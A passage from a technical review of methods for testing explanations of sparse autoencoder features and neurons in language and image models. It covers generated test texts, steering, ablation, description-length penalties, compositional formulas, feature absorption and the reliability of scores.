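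*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system with a better-balanced test. For each hypothesis, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. A control that activates the feature counts against the hypothesis, so the test can penalize an explanation that is too narrow, provided that the agent thinks of the right controls. For example, if a feature responds to month names in general but the explanation is "month names in wedding announcements", court reports that include month names would reveal the error, while wedding announcements without them would not.

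The system ranks the original explanation against refined ones on seven measures. A refined explanation came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because the system made up to four refinements per feature. With four refinements, a refined explanation would come first 80% of the time even if all five explanations were equally good.

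One of the paper's cases also leaves it unclear whether technology belongs in the explanation. The feature's original explanation was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the top refined explanation is "informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando identify the informal French as the main cause of the activation. Testing the feature on a few sentences of colloquial French about cooking would show whether the explanation should mention technology.

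### Training an explainer on activations

SAEExplainer, from He and colleagues, uses activations as a training signal. It works from the feature's direction, without example texts, and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand new features. A generator writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation among the four. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate and less likely to write a lower-scoring one. A second round repeats the process with the improved explainer.

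For the date feature, this reward would favour the narrow explanation. All four texts written for "month names in wedding announcements" have an activation of 10. For "month names used as dates", there is a 66% chance that four random texts include no wedding announcement. The right explanation then scores only 2, so training could use it as the example to avoid.

Taking the maximum also lets gerrymandered explanations score well. A third of the texts that fit the list of three months and a church don't activate the feature, but the score drops only if all four test texts fail to activate it, which happens about 1% of the time.

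He and colleagues tested the trained explainer on 300 new features from each of six layers. Its generative accuracy was higher than every alternative's in all six layers. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B it reached 58%, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 54% for GPT-5's. Among pairs of features with very different directions, 3.7% received similar explanations, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia. Narrower explanations would tend to reduce this figure whether or not they were correct.

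The paper's automatic activation scores use only texts written by the generator, including the ones that shouldn't activate the feature. The generator's instructions require those texts to be "completely unrelated" to the explanation, so the test never includes texts that almost fit the explanation.

In a human evaluation that used real texts, three people read explanations of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each one. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's, where guessing would give 25. This is good evidence that the explanations exclude close negatives, but it isn't evidence of recall, because the active text always came from the high end of the activation range. For the date feature, a text about a dated wedding would appear beside a similar inactive text, and a reader using the narrow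 explanation would choose correctly.

Recall matters because training makes the explanations more specific. One feature's explanation was initially "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it succeeded. After two rounds of training, it described shipbuilding and commissioning, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", including cancellations and the ships' fates, and every text succeeded. The first explanation was clearly too broad, but the perfect score doesn't show that the Royal Navy matters. A text about a cancelled French cruiser would test that.

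When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the explanations became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that choosing candidates with higher activations "inherently narrows the semantic scope". A reward that included recall on random activating texts from a corpus would favor broader explanations.

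### Features that seemed to be about reasoning

New texts can also refute a label that names the wrong subject. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to do this for features labelled "reasoning". Researchers often find such features by comparing activations on worked solutions and ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain more of certain words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds to those words will look like one that responds to reasoning.

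For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They measured the effect with Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation) and counted a feature as at least weakly driven by tokens if d reached 0.2. Between 45% and 90% of the features met this threshold.

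The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features with Gemini 3 Pro. For each one, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to and wrote texts that contained the pattern without any reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half the maximum on the original samples, and a paraphrase counted if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

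None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to academic phrases such as "We are given". A "reasoning" label loses recall when texts without reasoning activate the feature, and it loses precision when paraphrased reasoning doesn't activate it.

The evidence against the labels is strong for features that respond to a few inserted words but weaker for the rest. A search that stops after three successes shows that counterexamples exist but not how common they are, and a model given enough attempts could probably find a few counterexamples to most good explanations too. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings would give a baseline. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning might be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't rule out.

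### Changing the feature instead of the text

The tests so far change a text and observe the feature, but researchers can also change the feature and observe the model's output. They do this by steering or by ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero or to an average value.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use steering to score explanations. They amplify the feature being explained while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge reads the explanation and picks which of the three sets of texts it matches, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge picked correctly for 57% of explanations built from a feature's effect on the output, a modest improvement over 49% for those written from top-activating examples.

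This test gives little evidence about an explanation's scope. If amplifying the date feature made the model write dates, a judge would probably match those texts to either "month names used as dates" or "words about time", because the other two sets of texts would be about something else. More fundamentally, steering adds the feature's direction to the model's internal state whatever the text is, so two features with the same direction would have the same effect even if completely different texts activated them.

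The inference fails in the other direction too. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that records of when a feature is active don't, in general, determine what changing it will do. Natural texts move the model's state in only some directions, and an intervention can move it in another, where the records contain no information. They estimate the effect of a small intervention from the model's gradient instead:

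effect ≈ average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

H is the model's internal state, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to it, and F is an output such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive that output is to each part of the state. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, this estimate got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear fit between activations and outputs.

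In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changes this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. An accurate description of when either feature is active would not have predicted these effects.

Once someone has found texts that an explanation misses, ablation can still help determine whether the explanation should cover them. If ablating the date feature's weak activations on court reports doesn't change the model's predictions there, omitting them from the explanation may do little harm to a study of the model's behaviour. If the predictions do change, the explanation is missing something the model uses.

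Bills and colleagues replaced real activations with predicted ones. Of these interventions, only this one uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, so it can penalize an explanation with the wrong scope. With "month names in wedding announcements", the check would set the feature to zero in 900 texts where it is active, and any effect on the output would count against the explanation.

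## Penalizing lists, exceptions and long explanations

Tests on new texts expose an explanation's errors, but the writer can patch each error with another clause. If "month names in wedding announcements" misses a court report, the writer can add "or in court reports". If "words about time" wrongly covers "half past six", the writer can add "except clock times". With enough patches, the explanation will fit every text tried so far, whether or not it describes the feature. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, search for logical descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. They note that without a limit on length, their estimate of the best achievable IoU would rise to 1, a perfect score. Scoring therefore has to penalize extra clauses separately from measuring fit.

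### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue.

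A similar explanation of the date feature would be "month names in the texts shown to the explainer, and clock times in all other texts". It fits the ten examples perfectly. It would immediately fail on new texts, but somebody could then add those texts to the first half of the definition, and do the same after each later failure.

Goodman showed that whether "grue" seems more complicated than "green" depends on the language. "Bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer entrenched terms, which are those they have already used in many generalizations, such as "green" but not "grue".

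A common objection is that a history of use explains why people favour "green", but not why predictions that use it should turn out to be true. The objection partly applies to features, because a model can respond to things that have no familiar name. For example, one of the base64 features responded to strings that decode to readable text, and a strong preference for entrenched terms would have steered an explainer away from the correct description.

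### When a second category pays for itself

Sanjana and Tenenbaum turned the preference for familiar categories into a formula. They used people's similarity ratings to arrange ten mammals in a tree with 19 clusters, from single species up to the whole set. Each hypothesis about which animals share a property was one cluster or a union of two or three. Single clusters couldn't explain why a disease found in cows and squirrels seems more likely to affect horses than one found in chimps and squirrels, because exactly the same clusters contain both pairs.

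For a hypothesis h that contains all n examples and consists of k clusters:

P(h | X) ∝ (φ / (1 − φ))ᵏ · (1/|h|)ⁿ

The first factor is the prior, which falls with every added cluster if φ is below one half, and a smaller φ means a larger penalty. The second factor is the likelihood, which follows the size principle and is higher when the total extension is smaller. A hypothesis with one enormous cluster therefore has a high prior but a low likelihood, while one that lists the examples has a low prior and a high likelihood.

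Suppose that each added category divides the prior by 1,000 (φ ≈ 0.001), and take the version of the date feature that is also active on 1,000 texts with Java error messages. An explainer is given two random activating texts, a dated court report and a Java error. The smallest single category that contains both might be "texts containing a number", which covers 200,000 texts. "Month names used as dates, or Java error messages" covers 2,000, which is 100 times fewer, so the two examples give odds of 10,000 to 1 in its favour. The penalty reduces these odds to 10 to 1, so adding the second category is still justified.

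For the original feature, which is active only on dates, suppose ten random examples all come from wedding announcements or news reports, which together supply 800 of the 1,000 activating texts. "Month names in wedding announcements, or month names in news reports" then has a likelihood 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, times that of "month names used as dates". After the 1,000-fold penalty, the simpler explanation is still favored by about 107 to 1. The longer one would need 31 examples, all from those two sources, to overcome the penalty. If the simpler one is right, this happens in about one in 1,000 samples of that size, so the penalty works much like a significance threshold.

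The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain in likelihood from listing examples. Treating the ten examples as ten separate categories raises the likelihood by a factor of 10²⁰ over the correct explanation, but the nine extra categories lower the prior by a factor of 10²⁷, so the list loses. If each extra category lowered the prior by a factor of only 100, the list would win by 100 to 1.

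The formula does not correct for a biased sample. If all the examples are top-activating wedding announcements, the explanation "month names in wedding announcements" has a higher likelihood than the broader "month names used as dates". Each could count as one category, so the prior would not offset that difference.

The results also depend on what counts as one category. When Sanjana and Tenenbaum replaced their clusters with clusters based on the animals' real evolutionary tree or on word-use statistics, the model predicted people's judgments much less accurately. The categories that predict a language model's features may likewise differ from the ones people find natural.

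### Counting bits

Minimum description length expresses the same trade-off in bits. Imagine telling somebody which texts in a shared corpus activate a feature. You could send an explanation, followed by a list of the texts for which it gives the wrong answer. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

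For the date feature, we assume that each word of an explanation takes 15 bits to encode, enough to choose among about 33,000 words. Identifying one text out of 1,000,000 takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Errors | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A list of the ten examples | 200 | 990 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
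| Month names in wedding announcements | 75 | 900 | 18,000 | 18,075 |
| Month names used as dates | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

The list of examples doesn't lower the total penalty, because naming a text in the explanation adds as much as naming it in the corrections. The two month-name explanations are five words each, so a penalty on length alone couldn't distinguish them. Only the corrections can, and that requires texts from outside the wedding announcements that activate the feature.

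Goodman's point about language still applies but matters less here. If the code had a single word for "month names in wedding announcements", that explanation would take 15 bits instead of 75. That 60-bit difference is trivial next to 18,000 bits of corrections, but with only ten examples and no corrections to send, it would determine which explanation is chosen.

The same arithmetic shows when an exception is worth stating. Suppose the corpus contains two dated recipes and the feature is inactive on both. Adding "except in recipes" takes 45 bits and saves 40 by removing the two errors, so the total is shorter without the exception. With 20 such recipes it would save 400 bits, and the exception belongs in the explanation.

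The ranking of broad explanations depends on how the message encodes errors. Listing the 9,000 false alarms for "Words about time" one by one takes 180,000 bits, far more than sending no explanation. Listing the 1,000 active texts among the 10,000 that the explanation covers takes 13.3 bits each, for a total of about 13,300 bits, which is fewer than the narrow explanation needs. Anyone who reports a description length should therefore state which code they used.

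### Description length in interpretability research

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to whole sparse autoencoders. They treat an SAE as a way to send a model's activations to somebody else. If L of the D features are active on a token, and each activation takes B bits, the message for that token takes at most about

L · (B + log₂ D) bits

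The second term is the number of bits needed to specify which features are active. An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neuron activations directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active feature, but the same formula gives about 2,000 bits. The paper prints 13,993, apparently from multiplying by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding them. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance.

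They also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits memorized from the dataset, which is similar to an explanation that lists its examples. The narrowest had features that looked like small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

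All of this concerns the features themselves. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat activations and directions as the explanation, and note that putting them into words would take a further step. They did not measure the length of any sentence about a feature.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose broader criteria, drawn from the philosophy of science. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. They also call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

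log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

If both terms are measured in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. The explanation "January, March, October or a church's name in a wedding announcement" is easy to vary by this standard, because deleting the part about the church or replacing the three months with "a month" improves it.

Their measure of ad hoc additions is less suitable for features. An added hypothesis counts as ad hoc if it accounts for awkward data but the original explanation and background knowledge lower its probability, and the measure is the size of that drop. If most features have one meaning, learning that a feature responds to dates makes it less likely that it also responds to Java error messages, so the Java clause would count as ad hoc even when it is true.

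Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their criteria to rate methods, such as SAEs and circuit analysis, rather than individual explanations of features. They call the right measure of simplicity an open question. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they add that a good explanation must do more than compress, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

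### Logical formulas for neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) had already chosen explanations by fit alone, regardless of complexity. They described neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with single concepts from a labelled dataset. At each step, it combines the ten best formulas so far with further concepts using "and", "or" or "not", and keeps the ten results with the highest IoU.

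For 512 neurons in an image classifier, average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, scores were still rising past 30 concepts. Some long formulas were clearly informative. One neuron was labeled "bullring" when limited to one concept, but its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields and railings. Another neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three objects have vertical rails, though the list looks arbitrary at first. The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so a list was the only way to describe them.

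However, Mu and Andreas calculated IoU on the same data they used to choose the formulas. Allowing more concepts can never lower that score if the search can keep its previous best formula, so the rise doesn't show that longer formulas predict new images better. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, also points out that Mu and Andreas did not validate whether the formulas truly reflect the model. Formulas also became more distinctive with length, with 42% of the concepts found being unique to one neuron at length one and 100% at length ten, but adding arbitrary concepts would have had the same effect.

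Overfitting may still be mild in these formulas. Choosing one of 1,105 concepts and one of three ways to attach it takes about 12 bits, so a formula with ten concepts takes about 120. That isn't much freedom to fit a dataset of some 22,000 images. The risk is greater for clauses about rare concepts, some of which appear in fewer than five images.

Later studies changed the score or the search. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, confirmed that three-concept formulas score higher on IoU than single concepts for nearly every neuron. Their proposed measure, which is close to precision, is the share of images containing the described thing in which the neuron responds to it. By this measure, the single concept was better for 56% of neurons in one network and 38% in another. When they stopped adding concepts once the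 measure stopped improving, 245 of 512 neurons kept a single concept. They inspected these and judged that in 179 cases the single concept summed up the longer formula. But this rule can also stop too early, because precision tends to fall when an "or" clause makes a formula broader, even if the clause is correct.

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) chose formulas by inverse AUC, which hardly penalizes narrow explanations. The top-scoring formula was usually a single narrow class. Longer formulas scored better only when the researchers required formulas to cover a minimum share of images. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck" scored 0.96 and covered 0.3% of images, while a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars scored 0.82 and covered 1.6%. The researchers also tested whether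 a neuron's activations differed significantly between the images a formula covered and the rest. This test rules out some bad explanations, but an ordinary 5% threshold is too lenient when the explanation was selected as the best of thousands of candidates.

La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the approximate search with one that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. In datasets with overlapping concepts, the older search had missed that formula for roughly 10% to 40% of neurons. The improvement was small, with the average IoU of the affected neurons in one network rising from 0.073 to 0.077. Finding better-fitting formulas also does nothing to prevent overfitting.

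In one of their cases, the older search included an empty exception when it described a neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such images. The exact search found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, where the images can support it.

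These studies do not establish how much of the gain from longer formulas would carry over to new images. Researchers could measure this by choosing formulas of each length on half of the images and scoring them on the other half. If the score on the second half stops rising at four concepts, the fifth is probably fitting chance patterns in the first half. In practice, researchers set the maximum length in advance, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, and often choose three to keep formulas readable.

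### Features that need several descriptions

A fixed length limit doesn't account for some features being more complex than others. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. For such neurons, a one-sentence limit forces the explainer to omit some of these things or use a vague phrase that covers them all.

A description-length penalty avoids this problem because it weighs an explanation's length against its errors. For the date feature that also responds to Java errors, adding "or Java error messages" lengthens the explanation by 60 bits but removes 1,000 errors that would take 20,000 bits to encode. The penalty will therefore keep a real second meaning unless that meaning is very rare or missing from the data.

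Another option is to write several separate descriptions, so that the judge doesn't have to apply one long sentence full of qualifications. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* gives a neuron a formula for each of several activation ranges, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each feature five descriptions. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for a single GPT-4 explanation. Part of that lead could have come from counting only the best description. The researchers measured this effect indirectly by giving neurons descriptions written for other neurons. The best of five then scored 0.65, so most of the lead seems to come from the content of the descriptions.

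The lead disappeared for SAE features. On Gemma features, the best of five descriptions scored 0.54 and the average scored 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A competing method that gives one description scored 0.58, though the margins of error were wide enough that the two methods may be equally good. Five descriptions are probably too many for most SAE features, since each feature is meant to have one meaning. For one monosemantic feature, the language model's descriptions of almost every cluster mentioned units of time.

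### Testing each clause by itself

A score for the whole explanation may not distinguish a real list from an arbitrary one. For example, someone could explain the two-part feature as "month names used as dates, Java error messages, or crossword clues". If the corpus has 100 undated crossword clues and none activates the feature, the explanation still has a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.98, even though the crossword clause has a precision of 0 when scored by itself.

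This suggests requiring every clause to predict the feature on unseen texts that no other clause covers. Ten texts per clause are often enough. The two-part feature is active on 0.2% of the corpus, so there is a 2% chance that at least one of ten unrelated texts would activate it. If eight of ten unseen Java errors activate it, the clause about Java errors does not just reflect a coincidence in the original examples.

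The rule needs an additional check, because a list can be arbitrary even if every item on it is correct. "January", "March" and "October" all predict the date feature perfectly, but a tester should also try close relatives that the list omits, such as "April". For "Java error messages", the relatives would be error messages in Python or C++. If the relatives activate the feature too, the tester should replace the listed items with their common category before judging the other clauses. Once "month names used as dates" has replaced the three months, the clause about churches in wedding announcements adds only the 20 undated announcements. None of them activates the feature, so the tester should drop the clause.

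Exceptions need the reverse test, in which the tester finds or writes texts that fit both the main description and the exception, and checks that the feature is inactive on them. If no such texts exist, as with ball pits in dining rooms, the exception is untested and the explanation shouldn't include it. Mu and Andreas did something similar for a neuron explained as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which contributes to the label "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". This tested the exception on an input that the search had not used. However, they used only one selected image and observed the networks' answers, not the neuron's activation.

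None of the published pipelines described here applies the whole procedure. PRISM comes closest because it already scores its five descriptions separately. It could drop the ones that fail instead of reporting the best and the average. Testing clauses can't reveal a meaning that the explanation omits, so measuring recall still requires a random sample of activating texts.

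## Finding out whether the explanation, the feature or the measurement is at fault

A correct explanation can get a poor score for reasons that rewriting it won't fix. Suppose "month names used as dates" scores 0.60 on detection, where guessing gives 0.50. The feature may fail to activate on some dates for no describable reason, the test may contain unusual texts, or the judge may misapply the wording.

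The feature is the best thing to check first, because a fault in it limits every possible explanation. The next steps are to repeat the measurement on other texts and then test the judge on cases with known answers. If the score stays low throughout, the explanation is probably wrong. High scores need checking too, since even features from a model with random weights can get them.

### Features with gaps

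Training can produce a feature that doesn't activate on some examples of its concept. Suppose an SAE has one feature for dates in general and another for dates in March. It could activate both on "4 March", but training penalizes the sum of all activations. Activating only the March feature incurs a smaller penalty, and it reconstructs the model's state equally well if the March direction includes whatever the date direction would have added. The date feature then stays inactive on March dates but activates on all others. Researchers call this feature absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" feature that fails to activate where a more specific "algebra" feature does.

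If 83 of the 1,000 dated texts concern March, the date feature would now be active on 917. "Month names used as dates" would still have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.92. A test with 100 random inactive texts would include a March date less than 1% of the time. The exact explanation is "month names used as dates, except March". A description-length penalty would keep the exception, even though it looks like a patch, because stating it takes 30 bits and removes about 1,660 bits of corrections.

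In the expert sessions for *DECODE*, a tool for diagnosing failed explanations, one feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a second feature. The explanation "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" would look overfitted but be correct. Rejecting odd exceptions on sight will therefore discard some true explanations, and it is safer to test the exception on new texts containing "state". If absorption is the cause, another feature should be active on exactly those texts. If no such feature exists, the exception needs another explanation, and overfitting becomes more likely.

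### Measuring sensitivity without an explanation

Absorption is one reason a feature may be inactive on texts that seem to belong to it. Tian and colleagues measure such failures, whatever the cause, through feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature activates on new texts resembling its activating examples. Their method uses no explanation, so a bad explanation can't lower the result. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate the feature, including the ten strongest from a sample of 2 million tokens, and ask it to write ten similar texts. They estimate sensitivity as the share of the ten that activate the feature. In early trials they also included automatically generated descriptions of the feature in the prompt, but fewer of the new texts then activated it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

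The term "sensitivity" can mislead because statisticians also use it to mean recall. Here, low feature sensitivity lowers an explanation's precision, because many texts that fit even an ideal description fail to activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. About 6% of the features that looked well explained therefore failed to activate on at least half of the texts that resembled their examples.

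These results would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, so people compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". For real activating texts, the "indistinguishable" rate was 83%.

This is good evidence, although people can miss the same detail that the generator missed. If GPT-4.1-mini is shown mostly wedding announcements, it might write eight with dates and two without. The date feature's sensitivity would then be 0.8 even though it responds to every date, and a reader who took weddings to be the common theme might call the undated texts indistinguishable. Sensitivity can show that a feature responds inconsistently, but it can't establish everything the feature responds to. If all ten texts had dates, the sensitivity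 would be 1 whether or not the feature also responded to court reports.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The comparison covers only features that were common enough to supply 15 examples and still activated on shortened texts. These requirements excluded 51% of features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the two averages come from rather different selections of features.

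Dictionary size may not be the cause. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on GPT-2 that keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token. They varied k and the dictionary size separately, and measured how often a feature stayed active when they paraphrased the text. For rarer features, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, but stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 across the three dictionary sizes. Many rare features scored just high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording could push them out of the top k.

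Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect for k, with average sensitivity higher in SAEs that had more features active at once, at a fixed dictionary size. Both results may hold, because the two studies used different kinds of SAE and different new texts, and Huang and colleagues found the decline mainly in rarer features. Paraphrasing can also remove a real trigger, for example by changing "on 4 March" to "last spring". Anyone diagnosing a particular feature should measure its sensitivity directly instead of inferring it from the type of SAE.

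### Sorting failures by cause

*DECODE* sorts features into five categories, each of which suggests a different response:

| Category | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Retrain the SAE |
| Noisy activation | The activating examples share no visible pattern | Retrain the SAE or leave the feature out |
| Missed syntax | The explanation omits a pattern in form, such as a shared word beginning | Ask the explainer about form |
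| Missed context | The explanation omits a shared topic or tone | Ask the explainer about context |
| Well explained | The explanation fits | Keep it |

A person first compares features that have similar directions to find arbitrary splits. They then judge whether the explanations fit each remaining feature's examples, and finally look for the cause of each misfit.

Three experts tried this on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. Each assigned a final category to roughly 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. For all three, noisy activation was by far the most common failure, at 43% to 46% of all features, while 45% to 51% counted as well explained. These percentages are rough because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a later reference set, with an average F1 across the categories of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own labels.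 A rule based only on scores misclassified 58% of noisy features as well explained.

A feature labelled "noisy" may also have a pattern that nobody has spotted yet, as happened at first with the base64 feature for strings that decode to readable text. The categories also don't cover explanations with an unnecessary restriction, such as "month names in wedding announcements", which adds a condition rather than omitting syntax or context.

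Anyone checking an explanation should probably form their own idea from the examples before reading it. One expert who read the generated explanations first later reversed three judgments after a closer look. The two who started with the examples did not have this problem.

### How reliable a score is

If the feature seems sound, the next possibility is that the measurement is at fault. Van der Ben and colleagues tested four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) on SAE features from the models Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. Purity measures how well a feature's activation strength separates texts that express the described concept from texts that don't.

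They express reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the random choice of examples. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and 0 means that differences between features are nothing but noise. When each feature has n scores, a standard estimate is

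(B − W) / (B + (n − 1) · W)

where W is the average variance of a single feature's scores and B is n times the variance of the features' averages.

Suppose one feature scores 0.6 and then 0.8 in two runs, while another scores 0.2 and then 0.4. W is 0.02 and B is 0.16, so the reliability is 0.78. If the second scores swap places, the first feature has 0.6 and 0.4 and the second has 0.2 and 0.8. Both features now average 0.5, so B is 0 and the estimate is −1. The average score in each run is unchanged, so comparing only those averages would not reveal the difference. The estimate is negative when the features' averages differ by less than noise alone would produce, even though a true share of variance can't be negative.

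The table gives the coefficients for Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

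By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor, and no scoring method reaches 0.5 when a different sample is drawn. Paraphrasing the explanation barely changes the simulation and detection scores, as it should, but it does change the fuzzing scores.

The low values for random draws do not seem to come from explainers overfitting whichever ten examples they receive, because the explanations themselves changed little between draws. For one Pythia feature, all five described algebraic equations in nearly the same words, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts.

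The average scores support this. Over five draws, average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Bad luck with individual features should almost cancel out in averages over 150 or more features, and it should not follow the same pattern in two unrelated models. Something about each draw, perhaps the order of the texts or their ranks, seems to have raised or lowered every feature's score together. Such a shift counts as noise in the coefficient, even though it leaves the ranking of features unchanged. But the ranking was also unstable, since the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

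Agreement between the explanations from these draws can't rule out overfitting either, because every draw took its ten texts from the same 100 that activated the feature most strongly. For the date feature, all five explanations could be "month names in wedding announcements".

### Explaining twice and cross-scoring

A small experiment can separate overfitting from noise. It needs two random samples of activating texts that don't overlap and that cover the feature's whole activation range. The explainer writes one explanation from each sample, and the judge scores both explanations on both samples, always with the same inactive texts. Let s₁₂ be the score of explanation 1 on sample 2, and so on. Suppose that each score is the sum of an overall average, the quality of the explanation, the ease of the sample, and a bonus that an explanation gets only on the sample it came from. Then

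own-sample bonus = (s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2

difference between samples = (s₁₁ + s₂₁ − s₁₂ − s₂₂) / 2

In the first formula, each explanation and each sample appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their effects cancel and only the bonus remains. A large bonus is a direct sign of overfitting. A large difference between samples means that the score depends on which test texts were chosen. If all four scores are low, neither explanation described even its own examples, so overfitting isn't the problem.

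The following cases use recall on ten dated texts per sample, and the third supposes that the judge has trouble with sample 2:

| Explanations | s₁₁ | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₂₂ | Bonus | Sample difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "month names used as dates" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Each lists the months in its own sample | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
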